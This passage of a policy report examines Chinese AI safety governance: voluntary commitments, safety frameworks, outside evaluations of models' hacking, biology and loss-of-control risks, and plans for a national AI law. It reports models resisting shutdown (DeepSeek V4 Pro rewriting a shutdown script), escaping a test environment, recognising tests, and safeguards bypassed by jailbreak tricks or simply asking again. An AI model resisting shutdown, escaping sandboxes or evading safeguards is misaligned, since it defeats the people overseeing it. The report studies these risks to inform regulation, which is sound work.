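The figure of nine is the hardest to excuse. A result published a month after release is still useful for a hosted service, since the company can add a filter or withdraw the model, but a company can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Outsiders can object before a release only if companies publish results before it, and the nine developers did so about once in every 95 releases.

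In the AIIA commitments, firms promised to test their models before release and to disclose safety measures and risks, but not to publish test results. Withholding the results would therefore not in itself break the commitments. Adding a requirement to publish them would be an easy improvement.

### Missing frontier safety policies

A frontier safety policy sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared companies in *Indicator Risk Governance*. The comparison listed policies for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

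The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek still had no published safety framework. Z.ai was more than a year past the deadline it had accepted at Seoul. All three companies received an F for risk assessment, the category that includes dangerous-capability evaluations. Overall, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D− and DeepSeek an F. The institute attributed even these grades largely to Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. It said the companies showed "complete passivity" by leaving the most extreme risks to government guidance.

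The grades deserve less weight than the missing documents, because whether a company has published a policy is much less a matter of opinion. Seven reviewers assigned the grades, partly based on a company survey that Z.ai answered and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not. A company that tests carefully but discloses nothing will score badly under this system.

A published policy can still be weak. The institute gave xAI's framework a D, one notch above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had no published framework. France's Mistral also had none and came last overall. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally when a model approached a red line, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do.

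The finding on DeepSeek is out of date because the company published its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The policy includes an approval step, but that is only one part of a frontier safety policy. The step's value depends on which tests the approvers see and whether any result requires them to refuse approval. It is too early to know whether they will ever refuse.

### Two releases that went differently

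The strongest evidence of change comes from how two companies handled the risk that a new model would help hackers.

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity.

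Although no Chinese rule required it to, Z.ai measured what the model could do, published the scores before the weights, and changed its release plan because of the scores. These steps make up most of a dangerous-capability evaluation.

The main gap was that Z.ai set a release date without saying what finding would delay or stop the release. The two-week delay could give defenders some useful lead time, but it is short for a hospital or water company that installs updates once a quarter. During the delay, customers could use the hosted model by subscription. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could not control how people modified or used them.

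Z.ai was also partly responsible for the risk, since it had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the jump in the model's ability to exploit them went beyond what the company intended. If so, the case shows why developers need to test the finished model even when they know what they trained it to do.

A licence could have imposed some conditions, but Z.ai had not announced one when it launched the model. It released the previous version and a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them with almost no restrictions. A stricter licence might give Z.ai grounds to sue a business that misused its model, but it would not deter criminals who already break into computers.

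Moonshot, whose Kimi models are open-weight, said at the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 that it had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data.

Filtering hacking material out of training data, like the screening of weapons data that TC260 recommended in 2024, still works after somebody downloads the weights, because an attacker would have to find suitable material and train the model on it again. The protection is probably only partial, because much of a model's hacking ability seems to come from its programming ability, which no developer is going to remove.

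Moonshot did not sign the AIIA commitments in 2024, but it changed its training data to reduce misuse. Z.ai signed both the AIIA and the Seoul commitments and missed its Seoul deadline, but it delayed a flagship release. Signing is a poor predictor of what a company does. Both decisions were about hacking, where models had become visibly dangerous and scores are easy to compare, so they don't show whether the companies would do the same for biological risks.

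### Teams and a template

ByteDance has set up a new safety department, which fits the first AIIA commitment. Serious testing requires a dedicated team, but the department's value depends on whether it can delay a product that the rest of the company wants to ship. Outsiders will learn of such a delay only if someone discloses it.

In July 2025 two organisations outside the big companies, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. AI Frontiers describes it as a detailed process for monitoring and managing frontier risks. It is more useful to a regulator than the AIIA commitments because it sets "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings and call for stronger safeguards, and "red lines", which mark intolerable risks and call for suspending development or release. The two organisations also published an evaluation of Chinese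 and foreign models based on the framework, using test software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

Companies could adopt this framework now, and a ministry could copy parts of it into a standard. The laboratory's director chairs TC260's AI security group, so the people who would draft such a standard know the framework well. But the framework is voluntary, and the laboratory has no authority over Alibaba or DeepSeek.

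### Does voluntary practice lead to a mandate?

Singer gives the best historical reason to think the 2024 commitments could lead to binding rules. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up a joint pledge on self-discipline. Singer writes that these recommendations formed the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which took effect in 2022 and 2023, roughly two to three years later. A similar interval after the December 2024 commitments would run until the end of 2027, so the absence of a rule today is not yet evidence against the pattern.

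The precedent is weak because it consists of only two rules, and nobody has counted the AIIA recommendations that never became rules. The CAC was also already worried about algorithms and deepfakes, and might well have regulated them without any pledge. More importantly, turning the present commitments into law word for word would require companies to run red teams and set their own baselines, but it would not create a binding test for catastrophic risks.

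Voluntary evaluations also build the capacity that a mandate needs. Each company that runs an evaluation trains people who can run the next one, and officials find it easier to require something that several firms already do. The leading companies should be able to afford evaluations. Z.ai alone raised about HK$31.4 billion (roughly $4 billion) by selling new shares in July 2026, according to Merits & Tree's bulletin for that month.

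The commitments could also make a binding rule look unnecessary. MIIT could cite the 22 signatories and a round of disclosures as evidence that the industry is already managing the risks. This is a real danger because MIIT also promotes the industry, and anonymous test results make it worse by hiding evidence that would contradict the claim. So far, however, the companies have published too little for the claim to withstand close scrutiny.

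Competition may lead some companies to want a rule. A developer that delays a release or leaves useful material out of training loses customers to a rival that does neither. Western companies' retreat from promises to pause shows how hard it is to keep such a promise alone. A mandate would apply to every company, so careful ones would be at less of a disadvantage than if only they kept a promise.

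Voluntary practice probably makes a Chinese mandate somewhat more likely, and more so for cyberattacks than for biological weapons or loss of control. The effect is small because there is little practice to build on. California's 2025 frontier AI law could require large developers to publish safety frameworks because most of them already had one. Chinese officials who wanted to do the same could draw on DeepSeek's recent policy and a template from Shanghai, but most of the other leading developers have published no policy.

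## Test results: what evaluators have found in Chinese models

Chinese developers publish few safety results, so most of the evidence on their models comes from outside evaluators. The evaluators' findings give China a strong reason to require evaluations of cyberattack capabilities. The results on biological weapons and loss of control are worrying but harder to interpret. Chinese institutions could probably run a basic cyber evaluation on the country's handful of top models now, but they have shown much less ability to test for biological weapons.

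### Cyberattacks

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests:

- ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful attack it can.
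- "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The model has to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

The table compares Kimi K3 with the strongest US models. The US average on ExploitBench comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

| Result | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
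|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws used to run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed the whole attack | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was well behind, but its one complete attack in ten attempts matters more than the averages because an attacker can keep trying. If the true success rate is 10%, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could be under 1% or over 40%. The network was also easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built path to the target.

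Repeated attempts are cheap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long run on the same network costs about $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

UK AISI also gave those two models 70 shorter tasks, some suited to a data analyst and others to a security expert with ten years' experience. Overall, it found that they performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) similarly found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability matched that of a model Anthropic had released four months earlier.

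Defenders can use a lag in months to estimate how long they have to prepare, but a regulator can't determine from it whether a model is too dangerous to release. In April 2026 two closed American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had recorded. If the lag is four to seven months, open-weight models would catch up with them between August and November.

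UK AISI warned that its results could not predict this, but later Chinese releases fit the estimate fairly well. In August, GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on attacking hardened software. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, scored 81% on a hacking test, up from its predecessor's 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). It would have scored 90.5% if Moonshot had not removed cyberattack material from its training. The July tests are therefore already a poor guide to what Chinese open-weight models can do.

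*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim is to avoid releasing weights that would advance the absolute frontier of cyber capability. This limit rises each time an American company releases a better hacking model, so Moonshot can then release a more dangerous open-weight model and still meet its aim. A binding rule would need a fixed threshold, such as completing a given network attack in a given share of attempts.

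The models' safeguards did little to stop any of this. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used published tricks for getting around refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack step by step and did not state an obviously criminal purpose. Kimi K3 did not refuse such work either. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, UK AISI simply asked again. A model could therefore do very well on the refusal questions in China's content security test and still help an attacker with most of the work.

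Chinese evaluators found weak safeguards earlier. In July 2025 CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. AI Safety in China gives the main results:

- People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.
- 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without any changes.
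- The models rejected fewer than 40% of more advanced attempts to trick them.
- When testers asked them to rewrite code for malicious purposes, they resisted 53.7% of the time.

CAICT came close to a dangerous-capability evaluation here because it checked both whether the model refused and whether the code worked. But the published results include no baseline for what a novice could do without the models, such as downloading attack code from the internet, so the 32.7% does not show how much the models helped. The overall ratings are even harder to use because they combine misuse with ordinary faults such as buggy code, so a model rated "medium" might write mediocre code but have good safeguards.

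The Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partners also built a harder test, PACEbench, in which a model has to find its targets among several machines, exploit flaws in combination and get past real defences. In late 2025 they tested seven frontier models, which managed some simple attacks, did much worse on complex networks and never got past defences such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a significant real-world threat. That conclusion was reasonable at the time, but it needs retesting after a year of rapid progress.

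### Biological and chemical weapons

The best recent evidence on a Chinese model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and compares the model with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's model beat human baselines on some biology tests. The model might help users fix failed laboratory procedures and interpret DNA and protein sequences. In chemistry, it showed substantial knowledge but was not among the strongest models tested. Across all five areas, its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models.

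These findings justify further testing, but they do not show that the model could help a novice make a weapon. Someone can correctly answer a written question about a failed procedure without being able to carry out the procedure. A more convincing test would give two groups of novices the same harmless laboratory task, let only one group use the model, and compare their success. Such a test takes months and requires a laboratory, so a regulator would probably reserve it for models that did well on written tests.

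The evidence on biological safeguards is stronger. In late 2025, *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reported results from Concordia AI's monitoring platform, which tracks Chinese and foreign models. On one test of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the questions, while 35% refused fewer than 20%. CAISI found in 2026 that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI scored whether GLM-5.2 answered and in how much detail, but not whether it was right, so a detailed but wrong answer would count against the model.

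The Shanghai AI Laboratory's first frontier risk report, published in July 2025, found that no model had crossed any of the laboratory's red lines. For biology and chemistry, it could not rule out that most models had crossed a yellow line, the early-warning level. If Chinese regulators had adopted these thresholds in 2025, they would have had grounds to ask most developers for further tests without blocking any release.

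CAICT has shown less interest in these risks. AI Safety in China noted that CAICT's November 2025 safety report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks, although CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance.

### Loss of control

Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods. But when it faced shutdown in a test, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases. Adding guardrails around the model reduced this to 12%. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those guardrails, so the 40% figure is more relevant for an open-weight release.

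Neither number is very reliable, because the model often identified the shutdown tests as tests. This might have made it behave better than it would in real use, or it might have responded as if the test were a game and disabled a script that it would otherwise leave alone. Concordia AI rightly urges caution about these results. A regulator who wanted to set a pass mark would first need more realistic tests.

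The Shanghai AI Laboratory covers more of the ways developers might lose control. AI45Lab, the laboratory's page for the work, lists dishonesty under pressure, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), AI research outside human control, self-replication and collusion between agents. It recommends repeating the tests as models change. The second report in the series, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), also examines ways to reduce the risks, which makes the work more useful for writing rules, since a regulator who finds a problem must be able to ask for a specific remedy.

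### How Concordia AI's risk index works

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025 to track cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. The first report covered models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers. In each area, a model gets a capability score for dangerous knowledge and skills, and a safety score for behavior such as refusing harmful requests, resisting tricks and answering honestly. The risk index rises with the capability score and falls with the safety score.

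This is a sensible way to compare hosted services, but it can mislead about open-weight models. To simplify, suppose the index multiplied capability by the share of safety points a model missed. A model with a capability score of 80 and a safety score of 90 would get 80 × 0.1, or 8. A weaker model with scores of 40 and 70 would get 40 × 0.3, or 12, and so look riskier. If both developers published the weights and somebody removed all the safeguards, the indices would become 80 and 40, and the ranking would reverse. A rule on open-weight releases should therefore use the capability score alone.

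In its first report, Concordia AI found that the highest risk index recorded in each area rose over the previous year, by 17% for chemistry, 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology and 50% for loss of control. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models became riskier and then safer in the first three areas. Tencent's Hunyuan models became much riskier in biology.

The report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control stagnated, according to AI Safety in China. One likely reason is that developers know how to train a model to refuse a request for a nerve agent but have no equally simple way to keep it from doing something dangerous during an ordinary task. Chinese rules also reward refusals, which developers need to pass the content security test, but no rule yet rewards accepting a shutdown.

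In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold, far more than the 17% to 50% increase in the first report, and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform in July, so changes to the tests or scoring may explain some of the rise. But Chinese models' hacking scores also improved that summer, which suggests that much of it was real. The threshold has no legal force, so developers can still release models that cross it.

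### What the state tests

In 2026, CAICT opened another round of testing, which is voluntary for companies. ChinAI reports that CAICT invited companies to register, scheduled the tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publicise the results. The tests cover coding models, development platforms, AI smartphones, automated security work by agents, and how much coding an AI system can do on its own. The coding-model tests are the most relevant to cyber misuse. Most of the others check product quality or security.

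CAICT left most models unnamed in its 2025 report, so companies can't use the results to choose between suppliers. For example, CAICT said that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model tripled when users tried to provoke it, but didn't name the model.

On 18 May 2026, China's national computer emergency team announced a testing initiative on AI cybersecurity, guided by the CAC and other agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026). "AI cybersecurity" could mean protecting AI systems from hackers, using AI to defend networks, or checking whether AI can attack them. Only the last would be a dangerous-capability evaluation, and there is no clear public evidence that the initiative includes it. Digital Policy Alert classes the initiative as a testing requirement but lists it as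 "under deliberation", so as of May it did not require anyone to take part.

The other effort is a safety benchmark from the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which MIIT leads. In July 2026 the centre invited companies and experts to apply to help build it, so joining was voluntary. Chen reports that it will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the existing content security test. The benchmark therefore looks like a more automated version of that test, with more attention to false answers, data leaks and attempts to bypass safeguards. None of the six areas it will measure covers what an attacker could do with a model.

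### Where Chinese and foreign evaluators agree and clash

Chinese and American evaluators both find that the leading Chinese models have trailed the best American ones in dangerous capabilities and that their safeguards fail under attack. In Concordia AI's assessment, determined attacks cut DeepSeek V4 Pro's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Concordia AI also found in 2025 that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had consistently low risk indices. As a Beijing organisation, it has little political reason to flatter American companies, so its results make CAISI's similar findings on biological safeguards more credible.

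The sharpest numerical disagreement is between CAISI and DeepSeek. According to CAISI (2026), DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind leading US models at its April release, whereas CAISI's tests suggested eight months. CAISI's estimate is probably closer for general ability, because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that developers could not have seen, while DeepSeek chose which results to report. However, UK AISI found a gap of only five months on short cyber tasks.

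CAISI works out these gaps by treating models like students taking an exam. It gives each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI then converts the ability scores to a scale on which 400 points means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek's model should therefore succeed about 7% of the time.

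Developers such as DeepSeek now gain from making their models look as capable as possible, because customers want strong models. If a high score on a binding test could block a release, they would gain from making their models look weaker. Regulators could compare the scores a company submits with those it advertises, and investigate if a model that leads the market in programming scores unusually low on finding security flaws.

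The evaluators also disagree about what counts as a safety problem. CAICT has observed that foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. CAISI treats some of that compliance as a defect. In a 2025 CAISI test, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when it answered in Chinese and 7% in English. A Chinese developer that improved its score on this test might well do worse on the content security test.

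American evaluations also have a political purpose. MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags* says that the Trump administration ordered CAISI's 2025 comparison of DeepSeek with US models, and quotes the commerce secretary calling it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. That warning is fair, since Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's model often recognised when it was being tested. But Chinese officials are unlikely to base a release decision on results from a government that calls their companies adversaries, so they would need their own evaluators.

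### Could Chinese institutions run the tests?

The table shows what the main candidates have demonstrated so far.

| Institution | Relevant tests | Access to models | Independence from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Attack code, attempts to bypass safeguards | Open-source models and those that companies enter | State body, but needs companies to volunteer |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Cyberattacks, deception, self-replication, some biology and chemistry | Mostly models already available | State-backed, but develops its own models |
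| Concordia AI | Cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation, loss of control | Developers' online interfaces | Separate organisation, but DeepSeek paid for its most detailed assessment |
| CAC and its provincial offices | Content security | Test accounts before launch, some without filters | Regulator with power to refuse a launch |

No single institution has everything a mandatory test would need.

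Staffing should be manageable if the rule covers only the most capable models. Five people wrote Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If ten developers each released two flagship models a year, evaluators would have to test one about every two and a half weeks, which a few teams of that size could probably handle. Most of the effort would go into writing new tests, because running them costs little. That effort will also grow. CAICT acknowledged in January 2026 that AI safety testing was becoming more difficult.

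Evaluators' lack of access to models before release is a bigger problem. Most of the tests described here examined models that were already public, and Concordia AI published its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro more than three months after the version date in the model's name. According to ChinAI, which cites the Chinese AI law professor Zhang Linghan, this is hard to change because the present rules do not require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

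Kimi K3's staged release suggests a practical way to allow testing before a model's weights are published. Moonshot launched the hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary results on 23 July, four days before that deadline, which left time for objections. A Chinese rule could require a similar gap between a hosted launch and the release of weights, and let the regulator extend it if a result was worrying. A week is long enough to run existing cyber tests but too short for a biology trial.

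Evaluators would also need deeper access than an online interface gives. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers but did not remove the refusals trained into the model. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's model only from the outside, so neither result shows what an attacker could get from either model after retraining it. A mandatory test of an open-weight model should include such retraining, which Chinese laboratories have the skill to do.

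In cybersecurity, PACEbench and CAICT's work show that Chinese institutions can build realistic tests and check whether attacks succeed. In biology, the published work relies much more on written questions. Chinese universities have the specialists, but a regulator would have to bring them together with AI evaluators in a secure laboratory and decide who may see the results.

Evaluations have become more independent. Chang and Hsiao report in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that DeepSeek evaluated its models for frontier risks in 2025 without publishing the results. A year later, it paid Concordia AI for a public assessment. The two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not review, change or veto the findings.

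These are good terms, but DeepSeek still chose the evaluator and can choose a more lenient one next time. An evaluator that hopes for repeat business may also hesitate to recommend against a release. A mandatory scheme could avoid both problems by having the CAC assign an approved evaluator to each model and collect the fee from the developer.

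## Leaders' statements, legislative plans and draft laws

China's leaders now speak publicly about losing control of AI, and several agencies have promised a national AI law. No official has publicly promised to test models for dangerous capabilities. Statements are weaker evidence than rules because officials can easily drop them, but they can reveal plans that regulators have not yet made into rules.

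### What officials have said, and to whom

In April 2025 the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials who lead the Communist Party, held a study session on AI. According to the official summary, Xi Jinping said that AI brings unprecedented risks and opportunities. He called for faster work on laws and ethical guidelines, and for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Ministries treat these summaries as guidance, and TC260's 2026 framework repeats much of the list. The full discussion is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone mentioned weapons.

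Xi became more specific in 2026. In January, he warned about loss of control (失控) at a study session on future technologies. In July, in his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he applied the phrase to AI itself. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum hosted by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of AI-specific loss of control. "Controllability" has been a stock term in Chinese AI policy for years, but it can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and "loss of control" is harder to read in those ways.

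The specialists in the forum drew different conclusions from the speech. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China noted that Xi had asked for new laws, technical risk monitoring and emergency response. She expected "ramped up pre-release capability testing" and stricter limits on what companies may release. Arcesati doubted that China's leaders share the concerns of foreign researchers who study alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intended. The day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal had published an essay with a broader idea of human control that included preserving human judgment and power. A government with that concern might restrict AI in courtrooms and classrooms without testing whether models can copy themselves.

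Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another consultancy, noted that Chinese leaders used to mention safety near the end of a speech, in a list with other governance topics, but this time Xi gave it a prominent place. She attributed the change to Chinese models approaching the frontier, which makes the risks look less distant and makes foreign audiences expect China to address them. She left open whether the change was sincere.

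By early December 2026, no published rule had borne out Schaefer's forecast. Regulators could be testing privately, but Xi's speech also gives them reasons to hesitate. He reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI, and a capability test that blocked an open-weight release would seem inconsistent with that support.

Other officials saw the danger as coming from abroad. On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure. He called for comprehensively strengthening AI security, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. A ministry could respond by patching hospital and power-grid software, or by giving defenders better Chinese models, without testing any Chinese model before its release.

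### How urgent is the risk to Beijing?

In its November 2025 report, CAICT set priorities by considering how severe a harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. It ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT ranked data leaks from chatbots higher, as a medium priority, because they are likely and already possible, though much less severe.

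This is a reasonable way to plan next year's inspections but not to plan for catastrophes. A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of an event that kills a million people means 1,000 expected deaths a year, and few data leaks could do as much harm. Nobody can estimate the real probability well. CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation, but a method that waits for the technology to mature will tend to prioritize catastrophic risks too late, because regulators need many months to write a test and developers cannot recall published weights.

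In the May 2026 ChinaTalk interview, two American specialists disagreed about why Beijing has seemed less worried than Washington about weapons risks. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment offered a self-described "half-baked" theory that Chinese officials see terrorism mainly as a domestic problem and fear the United States most. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official responsible for China policy, replied that the Party plans for worst cases more than any other government he knows. He thinks officials assumed that AI added little to what attackers could already do, and that this assumption may be changing.

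If Gewirtz is right, good evidence that a Chinese model helps novices with a pathogen could change policy quickly. The same evidence would carry less weight under Sheehan's theory, and regulators would start with tests for cyberattack risks, since foreign governments also carry out cyberattacks. Chen's article fits Sheehan's theory better, but as state security minister he would be expected to write about foreign threats in either case.

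Experts close to the CAC have gone further than the politicians. In November 2025 a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a report by about 40 Chinese and foreign experts. They proposed shared testing platforms, cross-border warnings, and emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting model deployments. According to AI Safety in China, though, the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

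### The dialogue with the United States

An agreement with the United States could give China a reason to set up mandatory tests, and would ease the worry that only Chinese companies were slowing down. Gewirtz recalled that China at first resisted the Biden administration's attempts to discuss AI safety, partly out of anger at American export controls, then decided it had little to lose by talking. In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which is an important commitment but places no requirements on AI developers.

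The Trump administration initially dismissed the subject but became interested again in spring 2026, after Anthropic briefed officials on the hacking ability of its Mythos model. Before the leaders met that May, Sheehan thought the American side was pushing the topic and had very low expectations of a concrete result. He recommended technical talks on how to test for dangerous capabilities. Even these are delicate, because explaining how to test for a capability may help the other side build it.

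Both countries have since had embarrassing incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Reuters reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment run by UK AISI in August. Further talks were due in late September. In October, according to a Caixin headline, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told American visitors that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to develop and manage AI well together. His remark was friendly but far from an agreement on a shared test.

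China has moved faster to set up its own institution. On 6 November 2026 its legislature ratified the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that Schaefer describes as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance. The organisation might one day host shared evaluations, but poorer countries mostly want access to AI and may not ask it for safety testing.

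### Where the national AI law stands

China has no AI law, and the government has not published an official draft. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work on a law. Later plans from the National People's Congress (NPC) were vaguer, and by late 2025 AI Safety in China judged that the law was still under consideration but not urgent.

The project regained momentum in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research into AI legislation. On 11 May the State Council and the NPC's Standing Committee, which passes most Chinese laws, both published their plans for the year. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes both. The State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee set no date but listed the subject among its preparatory projects, which means that agencies should research and draft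 a law, and that lawmakers will consider a text when circumstances allow.

The planning commission repeated the promise in July and November. In August a foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating "research" into broader AI legislation, a more cautious word than the commission had used in July. Officials' wording therefore doesn't reliably show how far the legislation has progressed.

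In the November statement, commission official Wang Ruomeng described a "basic" and comprehensive law that would give the legal system for AI its "four beams and eight pillars", a Chinese expression for a load-bearing frame. Lawmakers drafting such a law would probably leave test methods and thresholds to ministries, so a catastrophic-risk test might come well after the law.

Three days later the Standing Committee ended its session. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists new laws on corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, a revised Water Law and amendments to 15 other laws, but no AI law. The lawmakers also removed Li Lecheng as minister of industry and information technology, so the ministry's priorities could change under a successor.

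The time a draft law spends before the Standing Committee varies a lot. Lawmakers first considered the cross-border corruption bill in late August and gave it a second reading on 2 November, according to Xinhua's *China's draft law calls for fair, equitable global anti-corruption governance system* (2026). They passed it about ten weeks after the first reading. The Antarctic law took around 11 months and three readings, starting in December 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's top legislature to review draft law on Antarctic activities, environmental protection* (2026).

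Getting to a first reading can take much longer. A government office asked scholars to work on a privacy law, and they produced a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled for years, and the law that took effect in 2021 kept little of their text. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) cites this history to warn against treating a scholars' draft as a preview of the final law.

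Many Chinese lawyers also oppose a single law, at least for now. According to AI Safety in China, two articles in state media argued in April 2026 that conditions were "not ripe" or that a systematic law was "not advisable", because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (钟, 2026) reports a rough consensus among scholars that China can't expect to pass a comprehensive law in a single step.

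Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants rules for particular sectors first and a unified AI law when the time is right. But Zhi suggested to Legal Daily that the government should raise algorithm filing and security assessment from departmental rules to a higher level of law within three to five years. That could give regulators a formal power to refuse a release and allow larger fines than ministries can set themselves. Regulators could then add a catastrophic-risk test to this system without waiting for a unified AI law.

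In the meantime, local governments are experimenting with AI laws. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in Xinhua's magazine 瞭望, describes these laws as exploratory steps toward more forward-looking national rules on AI safety. Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters, is drafting a law on its AI industry. Because the city competes for AI companies, it is unlikely to try out a catastrophic-risk evaluation requirement that could delay their products.

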